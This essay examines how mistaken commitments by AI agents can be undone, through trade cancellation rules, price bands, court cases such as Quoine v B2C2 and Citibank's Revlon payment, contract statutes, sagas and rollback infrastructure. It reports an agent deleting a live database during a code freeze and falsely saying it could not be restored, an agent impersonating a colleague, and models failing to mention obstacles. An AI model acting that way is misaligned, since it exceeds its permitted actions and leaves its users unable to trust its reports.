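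With the bands in place, FINRA (2022) proposed to make its trial cancellation rules permanent and to narrow them. In normal trading hours, its officers now review a trade mainly when the bands weren't working or didn't apply, or when a firm's technical fault produced a trade outside them. The firm has to certify that it had a genuine "technological or systems issue". If an AI agent misread a web page and then traded inside the bands, the trade wouldn't qualify for review, regardless of what the agent's owner certified.

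The 2010 crash offers thin evidence that pauses work. At 2:45:28pm, CME's system stopped trading in its share-index future for five seconds, and the price rebounded afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile stocks, and none of the cancelled trades had taken place there, though about 83 per cent of the affected securities didn't trade there at all. Some critics thought that slowing one exchange had merely sent the selling to the others, and the staff of the two regulators couldn't determine whether it had.

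The price bands' worst day so far was probably 24 August 2015, when a steep fall at the opening set off 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, and dealers struggled to work out what the funds were worth while trading in so many securities kept stopping and starting. The bands kept prices from falling to a cent, but they also hindered the traders who would normally have corrected those prices. Regulators later adjusted how trading reopens after a pause.

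A fault in the price bands can itself cause bad trades. On 3 June 2024, a technical problem with the published bands let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, appear to trade at $185.10, when they had been trading at over $600,000. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades at the false low prices. While trading was stopped, some customers of Interactive Brokers had placed orders to buy at any price, apparently hoping for a bargain. When trading resumed, they paid as much as $741,971 a share. Interactive Brokers asked the exchange to cancel those trades too, but the exchange refused. The broker lost about $48 million, mostly by taking over the purchases itself.

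People can also switch the bands off. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that junior LME staff working overnight in 2022 had suspended the exchange's price bands while nickel prices were soaring. It fined the exchange £9.2 million in 2025.

Bands catch sudden moves well, but they also follow the price down, so they are fairly bad at catching a mistake that many traders make together. If thousands of AI agents running on the same model all sold one stock steadily, and it lost 4 per cent every five minutes, the average would fall with the price, which would never reach the edge of the band. After half an hour, the stock would be down by 22 per cent without a pause in trading.

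### Limits on the agent's own orders

Controls in Knight's own systems would have saved it. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit limits, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. In announcing Knight's $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under this rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

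Pre-trade limits can catch several mistakes that cancellation rules and bands ignore, as the investor's $40 stock shows:

| The agent's mistake | Cancellation rule | Price band | Pre-trade limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $46 after hours | Probably cancels it, if the broker files within 30 minutes | Doesn't operate after hours | Blocks it, if the limit is below $46 |
| Buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at about $40 | No help | No help | Blocks it, if the limit is below $400,000 |
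| Sends the same order twice | No help | No help | Blocks the second, if the broker's check recognises it |
| Buys the wrong company at the market price | No help | No help | Blocks it only if she has listed the companies it may buy |

The broker sets its limits mainly to protect itself and the market. A customer with $500,000 in her account could lose most of it on an order that her broker considers normal. She would want the broker to enforce a lower limit, perhaps $50,000 a day, because an agent that has misread its instructions may also misread its own spending cap.

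A daily cap does little against small errors that repeat. If the agent buys and sells $50,000 of shares a day and loses 0.2 per cent each time because of a quirk in how it reads prices, she loses $100 a day, and no exchange will cancel those trades. After a year of about 250 trading days, she has lost $25,000. A $1,000 limit on cumulative losses would stop the agent after ten trading days.

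## Mistaken deals in court: Quoine v B2C2 and Citibank's Revlon payment

An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade within hours if its rules allow it. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, had no such rule when it cancelled thirteen trades in April 2017, and almost three years later it lost the resulting case in the country's highest court.

A principal with no other undo right can go to court. The court may set aside a contract she made by mistake, or order restitution, which requires the recipient to return money she didn't owe. Neither remedy expires after 14 days or 30 minutes, but both depend heavily on what the other side knew, which is hard to establish if the other side was a program.

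### Thirteen trades at 250 times the price

The facts come from the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran the exchange and also placed about 98 per cent of the market-making orders on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords, but nobody updated the program to match. The program lost its connection to outside prices and stopped placing orders, and it raised no alarm because the relevant alert was off.

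Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. On the night of 19 April, with so few orders left to set a price, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

That offer came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there weren't enough orders. B2C2 therefore sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the going rate of about 0.04 made them worth about 12. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's software didn't check whether that was enough to cover the trade.

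At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and moved the coins back. Under its terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A month earlier, Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website reserving a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that it wasn't part of the contract with B2C2. So Quoine had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

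### What Boonen knew

Singapore law gave Quoine two ways to do this. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew about the mistake. It is voidable if the other side only should have known and behaved unconscionably. Both tests depend on what the other side knew or should have known, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges looked instead at what the programmer, Boonen, had known. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Because it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, the judges thought his state of mind was the relevant one. They asked whether, when he chose the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They also counted anything he learnt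 before the trades took place, so an owner who discovers that her program is exploiting other people's errors and leaves it running can't rely on her earlier innocence.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had started with a much higher fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in strange market conditions, and thought such trades unlikely. His choice was opportunistic but not "sinister". The majority agreed, so the trades stood.

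The majority had a second reason, which may matter more for AI agents. Pulsar and Tomita believed that the exchange would work properly, and the majority held that this was a mistake about the circumstances, not about a term of the contract. The distinction goes back to *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer saw a sample of new oats and bought them, thinking they were old. The appeal judges said that a farmer who merely knows that his customer has deceived himself about the age of the oats can still hold him to the deal, but cannot if he knows the customer thinks he has been promised old oats.

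The Singapore Court of Appeal also relied on a 2008 English case in which a company settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because its employee was wrong about the date a ship finished unloading. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing, but the settlement stood. An AI agent that buys shelves using the wrong floor plan makes a similar mistake, and the seller could keep the sale even if it had guessed that the shelves wouldn't fit.

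### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority had set a test almost nobody could meet. Under that test, Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or believe that every possible trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. In an ordinary case, judges look at the state of the market when the contract was made, and Lord Mance saw no reason to stop doing so because computers had made it.

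Lord Mance's own test was what a reasonable trader would have thought if she had known what was happening. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and nothing had happened on any of them to explain a price 250 times higher than usual. Anyone looking at the trades would have seen a serious error, and Boonen's email suggests he saw one. Lord Mance thought it unconscionable to keep such a windfall after recognising it. He didn't think Quoine's carelessness changed this, since a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same thing.

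The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't bargained for a chance to review the results. A court that let them review the results afterwards would be adding a right they had left out.

On these facts, Lord Mance seems to have the better argument, because B2C2 would have lost only a gain that nobody had meant to give it. The majority's position is stronger for smaller errors. If the price had been 30 per cent too high, traders could reasonably have disagreed about whether it was a mistake, and B2C2 wouldn't have known for months or years whether it had a contract.

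Even Lord Mance would have protected an innocent third party who had bought the bitcoin. B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 didn't argue that these sales prevented a reversal, so Lord Mance didn't have to decide whether they did. Courts would often face this question if AI agents routinely resold their purchases within seconds.

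B2C2 won but didn't get its bitcoin either. The price had risen so much by the trial that the judge refused to make Quoine hand over the coins and left B2C2 to claim damages.

### A maker who can't predict the program

The majority said it mattered that B2C2's program was deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further once computers could be said to have "a mind of [their] own".

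Determinism in the court's sense is probably the wrong test, though. Even if a language model always gives the same output for the same input, its developer won't know what that output will be. Boonen's knowledge was useful evidence because he had typed in the number 10 himself and could explain why. With an AI agent, the developer trains a model on a huge amount of text and the user adds a sentence or two of instructions, but nobody types in the prices the agent accepts.

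Suppose a shop lists a $2,000 espresso machine at $20 because of a misplaced decimal point. A café owner has told her AI agent to look for good deals on equipment, and overnight it buys 50 machines for $1,000. The agent's developer has never heard of the shop, and the owner is asleep. If the court looks only at what the developer and the owner knew, it will find that neither knew of the mistake, and the shop may have to supply $100,000 worth of machines. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted two academics, Low and Mik, who had warned that anyone who trades by algorithm could become immune to claims of mistake in this way. The majority answered that it was enough for the programmer to have had the general *type* of mistake in mind. That answer helps the mistaken party less when no programmer planned the agent's response.

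It would still help in some cases. If the café owner had told the agent to hunt for pricing errors, she would have had the intention that Boonen lacked. The agent may also have left better evidence than an ordinary trading program. If its log contains the line "this price is probably an error, so order before they fix it", a court could reasonably treat the owner as knowing that, as it generally would if an employee had written it. But the court would first have to accept that text from a model can show knowledge, and people who wanted to avoid such claims would have a reason to keep fewer logs.

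Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require anyone to look inside the agent. A reasonable buyer who saw a $2,000 machine for $20 would suspect a mistake. But the test only works for obvious errors. The $290 non-refundable ticket to Denver looked normal to the airline and would have looked normal to a judge.

### Three approvals and $894 million

Three years after Quoine tried to undo contracts, Citibank tried to recover money it had never meant to pay. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recounts the events in detail in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022).

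Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020, Revlon wanted to pay its lenders $7.8 million in interest. Some lenders were also swapping their share of the loan for a newer loan. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. To do that, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the internal account number for each.

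Citibank required three people to approve the payment. The first ticked only the "principal" box, and the other two agreed. If each of them had independently missed one mistake in ten, all three would have missed only one in a thousand. But they all had the same wrong belief about which boxes to tick, so the second and third checks added nothing. Three copies of one AI model checking one another's payments could easily fail in the same way.

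The software showed a warning that "funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue, but it didn't show the amount. The employee expected to send the interest, so he clicked yes, and $894 million of Citibank's own money went to Revlon's lenders along with the interest.

Citibank found out the next morning during a routine comparison of the previous day's payments. Staff first blamed a technical fault and only began asking for the money back that afternoon. About 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten investment managers, acting for another 126 lenders, kept roughly $500 million.

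These lenders had a strong reason to keep the money. Citibank had accidentally paid them the full $500 million they were owed. Revlon was in serious trouble, and its debt was trading at 20 to 30 per cent of face value, so their loans were worth only $100 million to $150 million on the market.

### When a creditor may keep the money

New York law normally makes people return money paid to them by mistake, unless they have relied on it so much that returning it would be unfair. The managers invoked an exception called discharge for value. If somebody mistakenly pays a creditor what a third person owes him, the creditor can keep the money as long as he didn't mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

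New York's highest court had adopted this exception in 1991, in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International*. A company told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million from Banque Worms and then changed its mind, but the bank sent the money anyway. Banque Worms could keep the money because the loan was due and it had no reason to suspect a mistake. The court wanted people who receive a wire transfer to be able to treat it as final.

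According to the law firm Choate (2022), the managers won at first, when the district court ruled on 16 February 2021 that they could keep the money. They had received exactly what Revlon owed, and the judge found that they hadn't had notice of the mistake when the money arrived.

The Second Circuit reversed that decision for two reasons. One was that the managers had enough warning to make a careful person ask questions. The loan agreement entitled lenders to advance notice of any early repayment, and they had received none. The statements that came with the money mentioned only interest. Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent, and lenders represented by nine of the ten managers were about to sue it on that basis. They filed the suit about twenty minutes before Citibank first asked for the money back. An employee at one manager, Allstate, had asked "Could this be a mistake?", though she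 later testified that she meant a mistake in the report she had received. None of the managers phoned Citibank or Revlon to check.

An obvious problem with this reasoning was that the managers had nothing to gain by asking, since the answer could only cost them money. The judges dealt with this by imagining a careful person who would lose something if the payment was a mistake, and concluded that such a person would have asked.

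The other reason was that the loan wasn't due for another three years, so the lenders weren't yet entitled to the money, as Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* explains. The law firm reads the decision as limiting the exception to debts that are payable now, where the recipient has no reason to suspect a mistake.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August 2020, about 6pm | Citibank sends the money |
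| 12 August, about 9am | Staff begin the check that reveals the mistake |
| 12 August, about 2:25pm | Citibank starts asking for the money back |
| 17 August | It files the first of three lawsuits |
| December 2020 | Trial |
| 16 February 2021 | The managers win |
| 8 September 2022 | Citibank wins on appeal |
| 19 October 2022 | The appeal court's order takes effect |

The last date comes from the court records in Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Citibank noticed its mistake in about 15 hours but took 25 months to win the right to undo it. The money was still there partly because the district court had quickly ordered the managers not to move it. Revlon went bankrupt in June 2022, while the appeal was pending.

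An AI agent could make this kind of mistake on a smaller scale, for example by paying a tenant's overdue $3,000 electricity bill from a property manager's account. Under New York law, the electricity company could probably keep the money, because the tenant owed it and the company had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the bill wasn't due for another three months, the manager could probably get the money back.

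The builder in Leeds whose customer's agent paid the same £2,000 invoice twice is in a weaker position than the electricity company. Nobody owed him the second £2,000, so the customer should be able to recover it in court even though the customer's bank won't help. English law has its own rules on mistaken payments, but they also start from the idea that recipients should repay money they weren't owed.

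Restitution helps much less when someone's agent has bought the wrong thing. The airline received $290 under a valid contract, which generally entitles the seller to keep the price. Quoine's claim for unjust enrichment failed for this reason. The woman with the ticket would first have to get the contract set aside, and she has no good argument for that. Even if she had one, few people would spend two years in court over $290.

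### Section 10 and the wrong kind of machine

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sets a rule for some electronic mistakes. Every American state except New York has adopted the Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract without any human reviewing it.

Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistake she made while dealing with *somebody else's* automated system. Say a customer types 1,000 instead of 100 into a supplier's ordering page, and the page gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can undo the order if she promptly tells the supplier about the mistake once she notices it, takes reasonable steps to return the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The supplier can't remove this right in its terms, but it can prevent the right from arising by showing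 her a confirmation screen.

The rule protects people from machines that don't let them correct a slip. If a customer's AI agent orders 1,000 instead of 100, the rule doesn't apply because she didn't make the error herself. It also doesn't apply if she types the wrong number into her own agent, because she isn't dealing with anyone else's system. In both cases she can rely only on the general law of mistake.

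Another part of section 10 could be more useful to her. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Effect of change or error*, covers parties who have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the side that followed it can avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught.

Suppose an airline agrees to compare every agent's order with the customer's signed mandate. The mandate says "refundable only", but the airline skips the check and sells a non-refundable ticket. The customer could argue that section 10 lets her undo the sale. The airline might reply that the section covers errors in transmission, and that it received exactly the order the agent sent. It isn't clear who would win. A seller that wanted agents' business could avoid the dispute by promising a refund whenever it skips the check.

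### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL model law

A newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, deals more directly with mistakes by the agent itself. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for governments (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to make enactment easier for Commonwealth countries.

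Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law treats whatever an automated system does as the act of the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Countries can leave this article out, and the parties can agree that it won't apply. The guide says the article is mainly aimed at AI systems whose outputs are hard to predict, but it also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders, which could include prompt injection.

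Suppose a restaurant's AI agent orders 500 kilos of cod instead of the usual 10. The owner had no reason to expect this, and a supplier who knows the restaurant should realise that something is wrong. Article 8 would probably stop the supplier from enforcing the order. If the agent had ordered 15 kilos, the supplier would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

| Mistake | Section 10 | Article 8 |
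|---|---|---|
| A person types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's system | Covered, if she had no chance to correct it | Not covered |
| Her agent orders 1,000 instead of 100 | Not covered, unless the seller skipped an agreed check | Covered, if she couldn't have expected it and the seller should have known |
| A seller's agent offers a $2,000 machine for $20 | Same as above, with the roles reversed | Probably covered, if the buyer should have known |
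| Her agent buys a non-refundable ticket at a normal price | Probably not covered | Not covered, because the airline had no reason to know |

Article 8 wouldn't necessarily have saved Quoine. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when its program made the trades that night, so a court would still have had to decide whether B2C2 "should have known" about them. UNCITRAL's working group considered adding a rule for determining a person's state of mind when a machine acts for her, but decided to leave the question to judges. B2C2 could also have argued that Quoine's "irreversible" clause was an agreement to exclude the article.

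The requirement that the user couldn't have expected the action may become harder to meet as people get used to AI agents. A restaurant owner whose agent has twice ordered too much fish can hardly say that a third time was unforeseeable. A seller could make the same argument about anyone who had read a warning that the agent "may make mistakes". Courts will probably have to ask whether the user could have expected the particular mistake, since almost everyone who uses an agent expects it to make some.

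## Linked actions by AI agents and the arithmetic of late discovery

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database and then wrongly told its user, Jason Lemkin, that nobody could restore it. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had declared a code freeze, so the agent wasn't supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), it also disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

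The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature didn't work on databases and that every saved version was gone. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work" (reproduced by LatestLY), while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Either way, he got his data back only because he didn't rely on what the agent told him.

When he asked why it had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model can produce an explanation like this whenever somebody asks for one, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. The false statement about the rollback was more dangerous, because a principal who believes she can't undo a mistake won't try, and she often asks the agent that made the mistake before anyone else. She should check with the seller, the bank or the hosting company before she gives up.

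Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback and developed a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation probably helps most, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the live database.

### What a snapshot restores

Replit's rollback depends on snapshots, which are saved copies of everything at one moment. According to a description quoted in The Stack, it restores the user's whole development environment to that moment, including the database and the conversation with the agent.

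Restoring a snapshot can undo too much. Suppose a shop saves a snapshot at 9am, its AI agent deletes the customer list at 3pm, and the owner restores the snapshot at 4pm. She gets the list back but loses her record of every order since 9am, even though the customers have paid.

Waghmare and Sufi, whose database test lost a row in this way, also tried a three-way merge on text files. This gentler method compares the saved copy with both later versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept someone else's edit to another paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a human.

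Restoring only the agent is easier but achieves less. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. The agent's memory may then not match what has happened. A booking agent restored to its state before it paid for a hotel has no record of the payment and may pay again. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that current rollback tools allow this.

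They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Wiping the agent's memory would let it start again, but its account would still have the wrong name.

### A trip as a saga

Snapshots don't reach other people's systems, so for those an agent needs compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, set out the standard way to organise them. Their problem was that a long database transaction can keep hold of records that shorter ones need, so everyone else has to wait. They proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and giving each one a compensating transaction, *C*. The system then guarantees that either the whole series runs,

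*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

or, if the step after *T*ⱼ fails, the completed steps are followed by their compensations,

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁.

Suppose a manager asks her agent to arrange a trip to Chicago to see a client. It books through a travel site in four steps:

| Step | Compensation | What she can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Book a $290 flight | Cancel it for a $100 fee | $100 |
| Book a $200 hotel room | Cancel it free until 6pm the day before | Nothing, if she is in time |
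| Charge her card $490 | Refund $390 as a new payment | The use of the money for a few days |
| Email the client that she arrives on Tuesday | Send a correction | The client's time, if he has already moved other meetings |

If her bank declines the charge, the software receives the refusal immediately and can cancel the room and the flight, which ideally it has only reserved so far. Restate, whose software runs sagas, describes booking systems that reserve first, confirm later, and usually drop an unconfirmed reservation after a while. The email should go last because nobody can take it back. arc42, a guide to software quality, lists sending an email or a payout too early among the ways sagas fail.

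The compensations don't always have to run in reverse order. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* allows other sequences and lets some steps run in parallel. If free cancellation of the hotel ends in ten minutes, the software should cancel the room before it does anything else.

A compensation can also fail. If the request to cancel the room gets no reply, the software has to try again, and the hotel's system must recognise the second request as a repeat. Ordinary programs attach the same reference number to each request so the hotel's system can match them. Wang and colleagues point out that an AI agent may write its request from scratch each time, so the second version may not match the first.

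One remedy is to define the undo procedure outside the model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs each action, pairs it with an agreed way to undo it, and works backwards through the log when a task can't be completed. Other systems rely more on the model. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM drafts compensating actions when the workflow is built, using logic that a language model generates. If the model misreads a hotel's cancellation terms while planning, it could also plan the wrong cancellation. Given the Replit deletion, a log with agreed undo steps looks safer.

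But a saga starts compensating only when a step fails. If the meeting is really on Wednesday, every step of the Chicago trip still succeeds. The airline issues the ticket, the hotel confirms, the bank pays and the client gets his email. Nothing triggers the software to undo any of it until somebody notices that the date is wrong.

### Pausing an agent that has already paid

A principal who notices a problem will probably stop the agent first. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) explains why that may not stop the payment. In its example, a business's agent requests a $200 hotel payment, which the business's payment service approves and sends to an outside provider. No reply arrives in time, so the business pauses the agent.

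The payment may still be in the provider's queue and go through minutes later, or it may have gone through already and only the reply was lost. If the business issues a refund at once, the charge may arrive after the refund.

So the business needs to know whether any more payments can happen, and which ones already have. Nandi and colleagues propose three rules for the payment service:

1. It writes each payment in a journal before giving anyone the authority to make it.
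2. To stop, it closes the journal to new payments and grants no new authority.
3. It keeps every payment open until the provider has reported a final outcome, either paid or permanently cancelled.

In the example, the journal contains a flight, which the business knows it has paid for, and the hotel. Closing the journal prevents a third payment but doesn't affect the payment to the hotel. Once the provider pays the hotel, no further payment is possible, but the business can find out whether it has spent the $200 only by asking the provider.

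Nandi and colleagues proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that these rules are enough for a complete account of the payments. If *J* is the set of payments in the journal, *R* the set that can still happen and *E* the set that has happened, then once the journal closes, *J* is fixed and contains every payment in *R* and *E*. When *R* is empty, *E* can't grow, and true reports on every payment in *J* then show exactly which ones are in *E*.

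The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service. If the agent can also use a card saved on the hotel's website, closing the journal won't stop charges to that card, and the journal won't record them. In one simulation, the service's records were identical in two runs, although one run included an extra payment made outside the service.

In tests of the rules against a simulated provider, five scripted clients each sent between 8 and 24 requests for the same eight payments, some repeating their requests, and none caused a second charge. But in a quarter of the 40 cases, the provider hadn't finished processing the payment, so the service couldn't finalize its records. A stop button for agents should produce a list of payments that may still go through, and somebody has to keep checking it.

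### Who would pay for rollbacks

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and colleagues, proposes making such reversals a shared service. This "rollback infrastructure" would include both the means to undo an agent's actions and a standard way to request it. It could help people whose agents malfunction or are hijacked, and it could also contain damage. For example, if an agent spreads a malicious message that takes over other agents, the operators of the messaging system could withdraw the message before more agents read it.

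Rollbacks could also make some deals possible. Two people might let their agents trade on condition that the trade is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Without that condition, a cautious person might not let her agent negotiate with a stranger's agent.

Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist, because demand is hard to predict when the share of orders that customers undo may vary widely. They suggest that governments could step in if the benefits outweigh this drawback, as Congress did for disputed card charges. They accept that some actions, such as a robot injuring someone, can only be prevented or compensated for.

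They also worry about moral hazard. If rollbacks are easy to get, developers have less reason to build good safeguards and users have less reason to watch their agents, because whoever runs the rollback bears the cost. They suggest insurance terms such as premiums, deductibles and co-payments.

A deductible works better for large purchases than for small ones. With a $20 deductible per mistake, someone whose agent buys the wrong $290 ticket recovers $270 and still has some reason to check the next one, but someone whose agent buys the wrong $12 phone case recovers nothing. A single deductible for the whole year would suit an agent that makes thousands of small purchases. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable the agent is, which would give developers a reason to make it more reliable.

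### Six-tenths of a mistake, or 144

How many mistakes will there be to undo by the time somebody notices one? If a delegate makes *r* commitments a day, a share *p* of them are wrong, and *D* days pass before discovery, the average number of wrong commitments made in that time is

*N* = *r* × *p* × *D*.

Here is an invented comparison between a human assistant and an AI agent that makes only a tenth as many mistakes per commitment:

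| | Assistant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 10 a day | 1,000 an hour |
| Share that are wrong | 2% | 0.2% |
| Time before discovery | 3 days | 3 days |
| Commitments made in that time | 30 | 72,000 |
| Wrong ones, on average | 0.6 | 144 |
| Time to review them all, at 5 minutes each | 2.5 hours | 6,000 hours |

The assistant's employer can check the assistant's work in an afternoon, with a 55 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. Reviewing everything the agent did would take three people about a year.

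The agent's better accuracy makes a full review less worthwhile. The employer spends about four hours reading for each mistake the assistant made, while the agent's owner would spend 42 hours, because she has to read 500 orders to find one bad one. She will have to review only some of the orders and needs a way to choose them.

The real error rate may also be higher than 0.2 per cent. Nandi and colleagues cite Visa's November 2026 announcement that almost half the test runs in its benchmark for AI shopping had failed. A failed run doesn't necessarily mean a wrong purchase, though, and a business would be unlikely to let an agent make 1,000 purchases an hour if half of them went wrong.

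### The chance of noticing in time

Discovery doesn't always take exactly three days. A simple assumption is that an undiscovered mistake is equally likely to come to light in any hour, however old it is. Detection time then follows an exponential distribution, and if its mean is *m*, the chance of noticing the mistake within an undo window of length *W* is

1 − exp(−*W*/*m*).

| Undo window | Mean detection time: 3 days | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
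|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 15% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 39% | 99.8% |
| 24 hours | 28% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 14 days | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If users take three days on average to notice a mistake, the European 14-day withdrawal period catches almost all mistakes, California's 24 hours for hotel bookings catch just over a quarter, and a ten-minute delay catches almost none. If the average falls to five minutes, the ten-minute delay catches 86 per cent. Whether a window is long enough therefore depends on how long its user takes to notice a mistake.

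Real detection times are more clustered than the formula implies. Someone who finds mistakes only by reading a monthly card statement finds them after 15 days on average. If purchases are spread evenly through the month, she will see 47 per cent of them within 14 days, whereas the formula with a mean of 15 days gives 61 per cent.

Some mistakes may never be discovered, such as buying a non-refundable fare for a trip that goes ahead. If 30 per cent of mistakes are never discovered, even the 14-day window catches only 69 per cent, and a longer one could add only about one percentage point.

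### If the goods move first

Onward transfer can end the chance of recovery long before the window closes. Suppose the time until the goods or money move on is also exponential, with mean *k*. Ignoring the window, the chance that somebody notices first is

*k* / (*k* + *m*).

If stolen or misdirected money moves on after an average of one day and discovery takes an average of three, the chance of discovering the problem before the money moves on is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. A 14-day right to recall the payment is therefore only 25 per cent effective, rather than the 99 per cent it appeared to be, and extending it to 60 days would make almost no difference.

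If the recipient is another AI agent that passes money on after an hour on average, the chance falls to about 1.4 per cent. The owner could bring the chance back up to 50 per cent by also noticing within an hour on average, but freezing the money first, as Brazil's banks do, may be easier.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

Agents could shorten the time to detection by reporting problems. Suppose an agent furnishing a flat can't open the floor plan. If it tells its user, she can send another copy before it orders anything, but if it guesses the measurements without telling her, she won't discover the problem until the shelves arrive.

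OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, the company's newest models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Every product that uses the models may need the same instructions.

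Small changes in how often an agent reports its mistakes can greatly affect how many its user catches in time. Suppose reported mistakes take an average of one hour to come to light, and unreported ones an average of three days. If the agent reports 90 per cent of its mistakes, the user will catch 93 per cent of them within a 24-hour window. If it reports only 60 per cent, she will catch 71 per cent.

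Agents often don't act on evidence of an error, even when they have it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems of several AI agents working together. In 72 per cent, the record already contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

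An AI model, Claude, did the annotation for this study, and the only human check on its reliability was a comparison of some of its answers with earlier human labels. The study also deliberately included only failed runs, mostly at answering questions, so it doesn't show how often agents catch their mistakes and recover. The runs do suggest that a better undo function wouldn't have been enough. Restoring the agents' own state would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs, mainly because in most of the others the fault was in the plan or the instructions, and the agents would have repeated it.

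### Errors with one cause

The figure of 144 mistakes is based on the assumption that they occur independently. If that were true, the total would nearly always fall between about 110 and 180, and the owner could set money aside for them.

Now suppose the agent misreads a supplier's new price list about once every four years and gets every order wrong for the next three days, but otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still about 144 wrong orders every three days, but the owner usually has none to deal with and occasionally has 72,000. Money set aside for 144 refunds would cover only a small fraction of those.

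A shared cause also makes mistakes easier to find, because one discovery can reveal the rest. If a fault produces *e* wrong orders an hour, and each comes to light independently after *m* hours on average, the first discovery takes an average of

√(π*m* / 2*e*) hours.

With *m* at 72 hours and two wrong orders an hour, somebody notices the first one after about seven and a half hours, when there are about 15. At 1,000 orders an hour, all of them wrong, the first discovery takes 20 minutes. By then there are about 340 wrong orders, far fewer than the 72,000 that would be placed in 72 hours.

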